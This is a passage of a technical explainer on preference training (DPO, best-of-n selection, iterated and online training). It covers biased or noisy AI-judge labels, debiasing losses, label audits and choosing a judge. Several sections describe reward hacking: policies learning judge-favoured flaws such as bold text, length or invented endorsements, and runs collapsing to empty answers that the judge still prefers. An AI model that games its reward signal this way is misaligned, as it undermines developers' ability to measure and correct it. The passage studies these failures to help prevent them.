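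One could also try to find the flipped labels and repair them individually. Luo and colleagues do this by giving each comparison a reliability weight, which falls when the policy strongly contradicts the label. Their win rates were 53 to 55 per cent at every flip rate, better than training on clean labels. But the method also scored 52.8 with no flips, and a rival method did equally well while spreading its corrections evenly over flipped and sound pairs, so finding the flips is unlikely to be the main source of the gain. There is also a limit to how accurately anyone can tell from a single label whether it was flipped. Someone who knew that careful raters prefer A 70 per cent of the time, and that the label was as likely to be flipped as not, would at best still guess wrong 30 per cent of the time.

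### A bias that more data cannot remove

Suppose a judge adds one point to the score gap in favour of the longer answer. This is a bias of one logit, the logarithm of the odds. If careful raters choose a rambling account of the Moon's phases over a concise one 38 per cent of the time, their score gap is −0.49. The judge's gap is +0.51, so it chooses the rambling account 62 per cent of the time.

A developer who sees the longer answer win 62 per cent of comparisons cannot tell from the verdicts whether this is the case at hand or the earlier one, in which the winner deserved to win 70 per cent and accidental flips reduced its lead. More verdicts only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. A 62 per cent win rate is about 2.5 standard errors above one half after 100 verdicts and about 25 after 10,000.

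A one-logit bias toward longer answers reverses the order of a pair only when careful raters would choose the longer answer between 27 and 50 per cent of the time. Other pairs keep their order, though their score gaps are still off by one logit. A biased judge can therefore rank easy test pairs very accurately and still get most close ones wrong.

When label flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference, correcting for an overall flip rate doesn't fix the direction of the preference that DPO learns. Luo and colleagues simulated such flips and measured the angle between the learned preference and the true one. The angle averaged 0.38 with random flips and 0.59 with feature-dependent flips. rDPO, which corrects for the overall flip rate, brought the strength of the learned preferences closer to the truth but left both angles practically unchanged.

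Answer order is an exception, because developers can randomize it. If a judge adds one point to whichever answer comes first, a true preference of 0.70 becomes 0.86 when the better answer is first and 0.46 when it is second. The average over random orders is 0.66, so the judge still prefers the better answer on average. Shuffling turns a systematic bias into something much like random error. Developers can't randomize length in the same way, because it is a property of the answer itself.

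### Correcting a judge with a smaller set of human labels

A developer who has many AI labels and a few human ones can measure the judge's error on the human-labelled pairs and subtract it from the judge's results on the whole dataset. If the judge favours the longer answer in 62 per cent of all pairs, and people labelling a random sample of those pairs favour it in 38 per cent, the correction is 24 points. Mixing the two sets of labels doesn't remove the error, because the AI labels far outnumber the human ones.

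Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the idea to the DPO loss. Let $\ell(z)$ be the loss on a pair with label $z$, $\hat z_i$ the AI judge's label and $z_i$ the human one. With $N$ AI-labelled pairs and $n$ pairs that have both labels, their debiased loss is

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\big[\ell(\hat z_j) - \ell(z_j)\big]$$

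The weight $w_j$ is 1 when both sets of answers came from the same model. Otherwise it is a probability ratio that makes the human-labelled pairs representative of the rest.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, use nearly the same loss for image generators and show what it does to a single pair. Unlabelled pairs keep the judge's label. When a person has also labelled the pair, the training target becomes

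$$\hat z + \frac{n_l + n_u}{n_l}\,(z - \hat z)$$

where $n_l$ pairs have human labels and $n_u$ do not. Suppose a quarter of the pairs have human labels, the judge chose answer 1 and the person chose answer 0. The target is $1 + 4 \times (0 - 1) = -3$, so training pushes much harder against answer 1 than an ordinary label of 0 would. The extra force offsets the same mistake on the three quarters of pairs that no person checked.

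The guarantees in both papers rest on assumptions that a developer has to check. Both treat human labels as the truth. Both also require the human-labelled pairs to be a random sample of the pool, or the weights to correct for the difference. Pham and colleagues' result on learning speed also requires a judge trained on data other than the pairs used for DPO. If the policy labels its own training pairs, it can fit the human labels so closely that its labels match them, and the correction becomes zero.

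A more accurate judge reduces the number of human labels the method needs. In Xia and colleagues' bound, the part of the error that depends on human labels is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. With 20 per cent disagreement, 1,000 human labels reduce that part as much as 5,000 would with $\nu = 1$.

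The results below compare ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, the debiased loss, and DPO on entirely correct labels. Win rates are comparable only within a row, because opponents and evaluators differ between rows.

| Task and source of label error | Mixed labels | Debiased | All correct labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
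| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

Despite the paper's title, the first three rows test random errors rather than systematic bias. Xia and colleagues reversed 40 per cent of the labels at random and then restored the true label on a fifth of the pairs. The last row is more relevant because a small language model labelled the pairs, and a larger one, which agreed with it 62 per cent of the time, stood in for people. The correction still helped, but it closed less of the gap. None of the rows shows how well DPO would have done on the correct labels alone, so we can't tell what the cheap labels added.

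Pham and colleagues did run that comparison on an older image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training on 1,250 human-labelled pairs gave a score of 21.76 on an automatic measure of human preference. Adding 3,750 AI-labelled pairs lowered the score to 21.71 with ordinary DPO and raised it to 21.91 with the debiased loss. Human labels on all 5,000 pairs gave 21.88. When they held the human labels at about 1,200 and kept adding AI labels, ordinary DPO peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, while the debiased version stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the theory's prediction that adding biased labels eventually makes ordinary DPO worse.

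Pham and colleagues also tried a judge that agreed with people only about half the time, no better than chance, so its labels should add nothing. On the larger SDXL model, the debiased score was indeed the same as with human labels alone. But on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it rose from 21.76 to 21.90, so some of the improvement there probably has another cause.

This correction is harder to apply in online training. Xia and colleagues' online version has to reweight the human-labelled pairs as the policy changes, which works only while those pairs still represent what the policy writes. In its test with a real AI judge, on summaries, the correction raised the win rate from 77.6 to 79.0 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for entirely correct labels. The offline test used a different task and different judges, so comparing the two results is only suggestive, but a fixed dataset does have the advantage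 that the pairs to be corrected don't change.

### Comparisons too rare to average out

Random errors cancel only where there are many comparisons. A bad answer that trails a good one by one point still wins 27 per cent of the time, and if it wins the only comparison it appears in, the dataset has no other evidence to correct the error. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, describe two ways this damages a policy. In Type I reward hacking, a poor answer that is rarely compared wins by luck, and the policy learns to give it. In Type II, a good answer that is rarely compared loses by luck, and the policy stops giving it, even if the model gave it reliably before training.

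They prove that DPO and several of its variants suffer from both. In their examples there are three possible answers with qualities between 0 and 1, and training loses more than 0.15 of quality in the Type I case and more than 0.1 in the Type II case, each with a probability of at least 10 per cent. The 10 per cent comes from multiplying the 27 per cent chance of an upset by $1/e$, roughly the chance that an answer expected to appear once appears exactly once. This bound holds for any dataset size, because there can always be some answer that appears about once. Staying close to the reference policy doesn't prevent the loss. The chi-squared penalty that Huang and colleagues proposed can also fail here, since their guarantee requires the answers to come from the reference policy, and in these examples they don't.

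Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy has two parts. The first, which addresses lucky winners, adds a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of every recorded winner. A good answer that has won hundreds of comparisons gets hundreds of these boosts, while the lucky winner gets only one. This solves their Type I example but not the Type II one.

To protect answers that lost a comparison by chance, the method lets the labels change during training. Each label starts at its recorded value and moves towards the value that would make the policy's update on that pair zero. If the dataset compares two answers often, the policy learns the recorded preference before the label has moved far, but if it compares them rarely, the label reaches that value first and the policy keeps roughly its original ranking. In effect, the method falls back on the original model's ranking where there are few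 comparisons, which is sensible only if that model was decent.

The combined method beat DPO by 4.5 to 13.0 points across four set-ups on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from preventing the two failures, because the method also divides log-probabilities by answer length. SimPO, an earlier method, does the same and fails in the same theoretical examples, yet it achieved about half the gain in the set-up where the combined method gained 13 points. The theory counts repeated comparisons of the same two answers, whereas a text dataset usually compares each pair once, so what counts as "rare" depends on how the model groups similar answers.

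### Training on labels that ignore the answers

Offline training can work without unbiased labels. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a model with 8 billion parameters on answers from two smaller models. The 3-billion-parameter model scored about as well as the model being trained, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored much lower. The 3-billion-parameter model's answer was always labeled the winner, and no judge read either answer. The trained model's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on an established dataset, built with answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of verdicts from GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

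Many of the labels were wrong, judging by GPT-4o, which disagreed with 19.5 per cent of them. Relabelling the whole dataset with GPT-4o's verdicts gave a score of 62.9, so the wrong labels did no measurable harm. The direction of the labels did matter. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers to those of a weaker model, and its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, it fell to 63.2. Gains also grew with the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers, but levelled off once the preferred answers averaged about 0.55 points more on GPT-4o's five-point scale.

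Always preferring the larger model's response is about as systematic as a bias can be, but it works because larger models usually write better responses. Offline training therefore needs labels that match quality on average, and a bias does harm when the feature it rewards doesn't correlate with quality.

Geng and colleagues make this precise for a simple classifier. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher match the truth, with 1 a perfect match. Training on the stronger teacher's labels over the weaker one's improves the student if

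$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\, s \;>\; 0$$

and there are enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training. The first term is the quality gap between the teachers multiplied by the student's room for improvement. In the second, $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. With many independent dimensions $s$ is usually close to zero, so even two poor teachers can improve a good student. The exception is a fault that the labels reward and the student already has. If a policy tends to ramble and its labels favour rambling, there is no reason to expect $s$ to be small.

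A toy experiment in the same paper shows how much training can amplify an unwanted difference between paired answers. Geng and colleagues trained a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. It then wrote 81.1 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. They had chosen the number of headings as a stand-in for quality, so this counted as a success. But a judge that was simply biased toward headings would have given DPO the same pairs, and the result would have been the same.

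### Auditing the labels

An audit has to establish how often the labels are wrong and whether the errors favour some feature. Checking for favoured features requires dividing the pairs into slices that each share a feature the judge might reward. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) studied the failures of six AI judges and found that the judges favoured, among other things, long answers, specific-sounding details such as citations and figures, and answers to a question inside the supplied text instead of the question asked. An invented endorsement from NASA would count as a specific-sounding detail. For one judge they trained, length began to matter once the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one. Newer judges may have different thresholds, but a ratio of two is a reasonable starting point for slicing by length.

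| Slice by | Compare | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Pairs of similar length, and pairs where one answer is over twice as long | Preference for long answers |
| Format | Pairs where only one answer has headings, lists or citations | Preference for a polished or learned appearance |
| Answer order | The same pair judged in both orders | Preference for the first or second position |
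| Source model | Pairs where only one answer comes from the judge's own model family | Preference for familiar writing |

Answer order needs no human labels at first, since a verdict that changes when the answers swap places is already suspect. For the other slices, developers draw pairs at random, hide the recorded label and the source, and ask people to choose. To estimate an agreement rate $a$ to within a margin $m$ with 95 per cent confidence takes

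$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, a(1-a)}{m^2}$$

pairs. For 80 per cent agreement and a margin of 5 points, that is 246 pairs per slice. Ten slices would need 2,460 human labels, or about $2,500 at a dollar each, and fewer if some pairs belong to several slices. The difference between two such slices is only accurate to about 7 points, so an audit of this size will miss slighter biases.

A judge's overall agreement rate with people doesn't show whether its errors are random or biased. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 197 of 246 pairs in which one answer is much longer, about 80 per cent. People chose the longer answer in 123 of the pairs, and the judge disagreed with them on 5. They chose the shorter answer in the other 123, and the judge disagreed with them on 44. Random errors would give similar error rates in both groups, but here the rates are 4 and 36 per cent, which is strong evidence of a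 bias towards longer answers.

The audit also needs a second person to judge some of the pairs, because people disagree with each other. If careful raters split 70 to 30 on a pair, two of them will agree only 58 per cent of the time. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65 per cent of the time. A rate like that could result from a bad judge or from close pairs, and measuring how often people agree on the same pairs helps to tell which.

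If the errors are about equally common in both directions, developers can collect more labels or use the corrected loss. If the errors favour a particular feature, it makes more sense to relabel the affected slice, drop it, or use the audit's human labels in one of the debiased losses. With a debiased loss, slices that the audit sampled more heavily need lower weights so that the sample resembles the whole dataset.

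### Faults the audit misses

Comparing labels with human verdicts cannot reveal an error that the people share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who work for long periods under stress or with distressing material may come to prefer different answers, for instance more emotionally validating ones. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no measured effect. If they are right, raters working under the same conditions would shift together, and neither majority votes nor high agreement would reveal the shift. Shared errors also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If the errors in 246 verdicts had a pairwise correlation of 0.05, the verdicts would be about as informative as 19 independent ones. Recruiting auditors who work under different conditions from the original raters would help.

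A random audit can also miss rare flaws because it samples too few of them. If 1 per cent of answers contain an invented endorsement, a random sample of 246 pairs will include only about five that pair such an answer with a sound one. That is too few to estimate how often the judge prefers the flawed answer, unless someone already suspects the flaw and searches for it. The audit also gives no information about answers missing from the dataset, which is a question of coverage. It can understate a bias that grows when the same judge picks the best of many answers.

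Even correct labels can make a model worse. Geng and colleagues built two datasets by pairing answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with answers from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model's answers were better on average, so an audit would have found no problem with the labels in either dataset, yet training on them lowered the 8-billion-parameter student's scores. The probabilities of both the winning and the losing answers fell during training. They tentatively suggest that both answers were much better than the student's own, so the student was learning to avoid good answers.

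## Building preference pairs by selection and in repeated rounds

An audit starts from pairs that already exist, but in many pipelines the judge's scores also determine which answers go into the pairs. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, typically five, and a reward model scores them. DPO then trains on a pair made up of the highest-scoring answer, labeled as chosen, and the lowest-scoring, labeled as rejected. Developers often call this offline because the judge finishes scoring before training begins. But picking the highest-scoring of several answers already selects for whatever the judge scores highly, including answers it overrates.

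### What wins when the judge picks from n answers

For an answer $y$, let $F$ be the share of the policy's answers that the judge scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-$ the share it scores strictly lower. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that $y$ is the best of $n$ samples with probability $F^n - (F^-)^n$. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of answers contain an invented endorsement and the judge scores these highest. These answers have $F = 1$ and $F^- = 0.99$, so a flawed answer wins with probability $1 - 0.99^n$.

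Selection also moves the chosen answers away from the reference policy. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

with natural logarithms. Many earlier papers had treated this bound as the exact value. It is nearly exact when every single answer is improbable and no two have the same score, but it can be far too high otherwise. The last column below gives the true divergence for a judge that gives only two scores, one for flawed answers and one for the rest, with ties broken at random.

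| Answers per prompt | Flawed share of chosen answers | Bound on divergence | Divergence in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.84 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.17 | 1.50 |

These divergences are small. The DPO runs in Song and colleagues' summarization experiment had divergences of 45 and 69, while a policy that invented an endorsement in every response would need only $\ln 100$, or 4.6. A limit on divergence that looks strict can therefore allow a fairly common flaw. An audit of random pairs wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would find the flaw in 2 per cent of winners, whereas selection would raise that share to half.

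The judge's own win rates are weak evidence of whether selection worked. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of $n$ answers beats an ordinary answer at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 98 per cent for $n = 64$. A judge that gave each answer an arbitrary fixed score would also produce a win rate close to that.

Still, selection often does what developers want. Suppose the judge's errors are normally distributed, are independent of quality, and have half its standard deviation. Then a fifth of the winner's lead is error, whatever the value of $n$, and the rest is quality. Taking the best of 64 responses raises quality by about 2.1 standard deviations, while error adds another 0.5 to the score. Selection works less well when responses contain flaws like the endorsement, which are rare but which the judge greatly overrates.

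### What DPO learns from selected pairs

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns when the winner comes from best-of-$n$ selection. If the rejected answer is an independent sample from the policy, the learned score is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best-of-}n}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

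where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the distribution that the samples came from. In practice developers usually reject either a random one of the remaining answers ("best-vs-random") or the worst ("best-vs-worst"). With best-vs-random pairs the formula is only approximate, but it becomes more accurate as $n$ grows. With best-vs-worst pairs the learned score approaches a different target, in which the probability of being the worst of $n$ answers replaces $P_{\text{base}}$.

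When the rejected answer is an independent sample, DPO fits the policy's implied scores to the formula above. If the samples came from the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, ideal training therefore ends exactly at the best-of-$n$ distribution, where 47 per cent of answers are flawed for $n = 64$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the probability ratio is raised to the tenth power, and 92 per cent of answers are flawed even for $n = 2$. Real runs stop well short of that endpoint, so the share of the data that rewards the flaw matters more. Among 60,000 pairs, about 1,200 have a flawed winner at $n = 2$, compared with 28,500 at $n = 64$.

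### Whether larger n gives better models

Xiao and colleagues raised $n$ from 5 to 200 for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With best-vs-worst pairs, AlpacaEval scores fluctuated or fell. To find out why, they built 21 datasets from 200 samples per prompt, taking the chosen and rejected answers from different points in the score distribution. The best results generally came from pairing a chosen answer about two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected one about two below. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on these pairs won 48.2 per cent of comparisons after correction for length, about 3 points more than with best-vs-worst pairs.

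The rejected answers, rather than the judge's errors, seem to have caused most of the decline. When Xiao and colleagues rejected the lowest of five random samples and picked the winner from a growing pool of $n$ answers, scores rose with $n$, up to a point. Best-vs-worst pairs also had the lowest training loss but did not give the best results, which suggests that the worst answers were too easy to tell apart from the best.

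This isn't good evidence that the winners were sound, though. The main reward model in these experiments was ArmoRM, and a 2024 test of format bias found that it preferred the version with bold text in 98 per cent of otherwise identical pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from the family that grades AlpacaEval, did so in 89.5 per cent of pairs. A policy that had only learned to use more bold text could have scored well with both, since AlpacaEval corrects only for length.

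Pukdee and colleagues find a different drawback of large $n$. Score gaps grow roughly in proportion to $n$, which makes each comparison easier to learn from, but few comparisons are between two middling answers because almost all of them include a top answer. In simulations with 131,072 pairs, $n = 2$ beat $n = 8$ by up to 10 points of accuracy. On real prompts, large $n$ never did worse, but its advantage shrank as the data grew. They assume throughout that the judge correctly identifies the best answer. Under the same theory, training with a flawed judge recovers that judge's ranking.

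### How repeated rounds compound selection

Suppose the policy learns to write the answers that best-of-4 selection would have chosen. In the next round, each of its four new answers is equivalent to the best of four from the original policy, so the winner is equivalent to the original policy's best of 16. *BOND* (2024), which trains a policy to imitate best-of-$n$ selection, uses the general rule that $M$ rounds of best-of-$n$ equal one round of best-of-$n^M$.

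Three rounds of best-of-4 are thus equivalent to one round of best-of-64. They bring the endorsement flaw to 47 per cent of the winners with 12 samples per prompt, and a fourth round brings it to 92 per cent. In general, a flaw with frequency $p$ makes up half of the winners when $n^M$ reaches about $0.7/p$. With best-of-4, a flaw in one answer out of 10,000 reaches that share between the sixth and seventh rounds, provided that it appears in the samples. DPO doesn't imitate the winners exactly, and with a small $\beta$ it can move further in each round.

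From the second round onwards, the judge must therefore be as robust as an online judge, because it is scoring answers shaped by its own earlier verdicts. With a large $n$, it needs that robustness even in the first round, because if a flaw that the judge rewards is common enough to appear in most sets of candidates, answers with that flaw will win most of them.

### The format-bias experiment of 2024

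*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports the test that revealed ArmoRM's bias toward bold text. The models are now old, but the experiment traces one bias from the labels to the policy. Zhang and colleagues first removed every answer with bold text or lists from a preference dataset. They then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the winner had this formatting.

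A small amount of biased data increased the reward model's preference for lists and bold text. With no added pairs, the model preferred the version with a list 51 per cent of the time. This rose to 71.5 per cent when the added pairs amounted to 0.14 per cent of the data, and to 77.5 per cent at 0.7 per cent. For bold text, adding 0.7 per cent raised the preference from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues next used biased reward models to pair the highest- and lowest-scoring of five samples for each prompt. They compared one offline DPO run on 60,000 prompts with three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, so both used the same number of judge queries. After the first round, the policy trained on 20,000 pairs used the favoured formatting about as much as the offline policy trained on all 60,000, and the later rounds raised its use well above that level. PPO, a standard online algorithm, also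 led to more of this formatting than offline DPO.

The compounding rule predicts this pattern. An offline run's winners are the best of five however many prompts it has, whereas three successive rounds produce winners equivalent to the best of 5, 25 and 125. If 1 per cent of the initial responses had a flaw that always won, the flaw would appear in 5, 22 and 72 per cent of the winners in those rounds.

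Deleting every pair that contained the formatting eliminated the bias, but it also removed 57 per cent of the data, and the reward model became less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had more success splitting the reward into a quality score and a format score, then discarding the format score. The preference for bold text fell from 89 to 50.5 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

Repeated rounds of preference training can strengthen a trait even without a judge. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a trait such as superstitious optimism and then ran DPO in rounds, always treating the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When each round continued from the last model, the trait often grew, in some runs to an extreme. The last model also served as the reference policy in these runs, so each round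 penalized drift only from that model. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait mostly stayed level or faded.

### Semi-online training with a reward model

In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, semi-online training matched online training when a program checked the answers. They also trained on 1,000 ordinary user requests, where they used a reward model as judge and paired the best response to each request with the worst. They again varied the refresh interval $s$ and graded the results on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with GPT-4o and an older GPT-4 as evaluators.

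| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

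Every semi-online and online run beat offline DPO, usually by a wide margin, but their order depends on the evaluator. On Arena-Hard, online DPO scores 5 points above GRPO with GPT-4 as the evaluator and 4 points below it with GPT-4o. Refreshing every ten updates barely lowers the score with GPT-4 but lowers it by 7 points with GPT-4o.

Semi-online training is practical because the answers for a whole interval can be generated in parallel. An interval of 100 updates had worked well for mathematics but was too unstable here, and would have meant about three passes over the 1,000 prompts without new answers. At $s = 10$, a full run of 1,500 updates still refreshes the answers 150 times, so its demands on the judge are much closer to those of online training than to those of offline training.

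The reward model also failed to detect a serious loss in mathematical accuracy. Online DPO on user requests alone nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score under GPT-4o, from 32.0 to 62.8, but accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. Training on both user requests and mathematics, with the checking program judging the mathematics, gave an AlpacaEval score of 65.6 and Math500 accuracy of 57.3 per cent.

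### The same algorithm with different judges

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) ran online DPO with several judges and tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks that the judges never saw. Each win rate is against the starting model, as scored by the judge from that run. The table gives averages over three runs of Llama-3.2-3B, with a small, weak reward model (DeBERTa) and a much stronger one (Skywork) as judges.

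| Task | Weak judge: win rate | Weak judge: change in accuracy | Strong judge: win rate | Strong judge: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 74% | −11.5 | 77% | +0.2 |
| Helpfulness | 96% | +2.2 | 93% | −1.6 |
| General requests | 81% | +1.1 | 46% | −10.4 |

On harmlessness, the weak judge did damage and the strong one did not, as expected. On general requests, the strong judge's runs lost accuracy instead. The two large losses have standard deviations of 16 and 18 points, about what one collapsed run out of three would produce. A judge's general strength and a single successful run are therefore both weak evidence that it is safe for a particular task.

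The win rate doesn't reliably reveal a collapse. With the weak judge on harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B won 98 per cent of comparisons while its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. In a run with Gemma-2B and a reward model built for safety, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 updates. By update 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, and the judge still preferred them to the starting model's answers more than 70 per cent of the time.

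### What a developer can change, and what it costs

**Sampling fewer answers.** Going from best-of-64 to best-of-4 cuts the share of winners that are flawed from 47 to 4 per cent. But the winners are weaker, about one standard deviation above the average score instead of 2.3, and more pairs are needed. In Pukdee and colleagues' test on real prompts, 8,192 pairs at $n = 2$ gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs at $n = 16$, with half as many generated answers. They recommend a large $n$ when labels are scarce, because they count at most about $\log_2 n$ comparisons to find the best of $n$. That is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes $n - 1$ comparisons in total. Sixteen answers therefore need 15 comparisons, so the smaller dataset would take 30,720 human verdicts and the larger one 8,192. The advice holds only if a rater can pick the best of sixteen at a glance, as may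 be possible with images.

**Pairing answers at random** removes the selection pressure within a round, but more of the pairs will be close and therefore less informative. Oh and colleagues compared random pairing with a method that looks for informative pairs. That method took 20 times as long per cycle and gave no consistent gain in win rate, although it prevented some collapses on the harmlessness task. Random pairing does not reduce compounding between rounds, and several of the runs that collapsed used it.

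**Adding a second judge.** Suppose one judge ranks answers with endorsements first, another ranks them last, and each prompt goes to one of the two at random. With best-vs-worst pairs from 64 answers, an answer with the flaw wins in 24 per cent of pairs and loses in 24 per cent, so the two effects roughly cancel. This needs no extra scoring. Keeping only pairs both judges agree on is stricter, but it doubles the scoring and discards pairs. Neither approach helps with a bias the judges share. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo favoured emojis 87 per cent of the time and a reward model called FsfairX only 15 per cent, so each could have corrected the other on emojis, but both favoured bold text about nine times out of ten or more.

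*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated collecting fresh human labels in each of four rounds. In place of human raters, it used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the gold judge, whose judgments the experiment treated as correct. In each round, the gold judge labelled pairs of responses that the latest policy had written to 1,000 prompts. A much smaller reward model learned from those labels and was then used to train the policy. After one round, optimising the policy far enough sent its gold score below zero. After four rounds the score stayed positive, though most of the improvement came in the first three and a small gap between the two reward models remained.

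At a dollar per label, 1,000 new verdicts cost about $1,000 a round, much less than labelling a whole dataset. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds gave the best results, so by the fourth round it had four times as much data to process as in the first. Averaging small reward models from successive rounds added little. Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart the policy from its original checkpoint each round, even though this discards the previous round's policy training. When they continued from the last policy, it couldn't recover from its early exploitation of the reward model, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round.

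## Testing a judge before online training

Developers often choose a judge by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of labeled answers written by other models. In online training, the judge scores the policy's answers, which change in response to those scores. A useful test therefore has to involve the policy as well as the judge.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, compared benchmark scores with how well the judges worked in practice. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most of these areas the judge must pick the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The researchers first had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with 8 billion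 parameters. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks.

They then used 17 reward models as judges to train the same model with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and an offline DPO model from the same family scored 60.3.

| Judges | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's lineage, matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
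| Three of the same kind, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two from the policy's lineage, other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three from another lineage | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The last two columns average different tasks, so they can't be compared with each other. The benchmark identified the very bad judges. Among the nine well-matched judges, benchmark score made no visible difference to the trained policies. The judges' scores spanned 19 points, but the policies finished within 1.2 points of one another, and the best policy learned from the judge with the second-lowest score of the nine.

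The three judges with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues had built them on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but was trained differently afterward. One of the three was trained on the same preference data as several of the well-matched judges, so a difference in lineage alone seems to be enough to limit the policy's improvement. Weakening the KL penalty did not bring the three judges' results up to those of the well-matched judges.

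These Llama-based judges were also the best at picking from 16 of the policy's own answers. They could evidently rank the policy's answers before training, yet training with them improved the policy little, for reasons that remain unclear. Reward models score text from their own base model slightly higher, which might push a policy from another model family towards an unfamiliar style, but the experiments don't test that explanation. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring judge's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the judge.

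The plateau is also weak evidence about whether the policy exploits a judge. For each judge, the table gives the best checkpoint found during training, so a judge that the policy exploited soon after that checkpoint would look as good as one that stayed reliable.

In other comparisons, outcomes differed more. *R-Align* (2026) tested two language-model judges with similar scores on three benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving under one and collapsed under the other, though the reward from the judge rose steadily in both runs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best results on Arena-Hard, while the policy trained with the smallest tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Benchmark scores were a rough guide to quality overall, but vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more.

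### An accurate judge can teach slowly

Accuracy measures only whether a judge ranks answers correctly. Suppose one judge scores four answers to the Moon question 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and another scores them 0.52, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.50. Both judges rank the answers correctly, but an algorithm that learns from score differences gets a signal twenty times weaker from the second judge.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a lower limit on training time that depends on this spread. Up to factors unrelated to the variance, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

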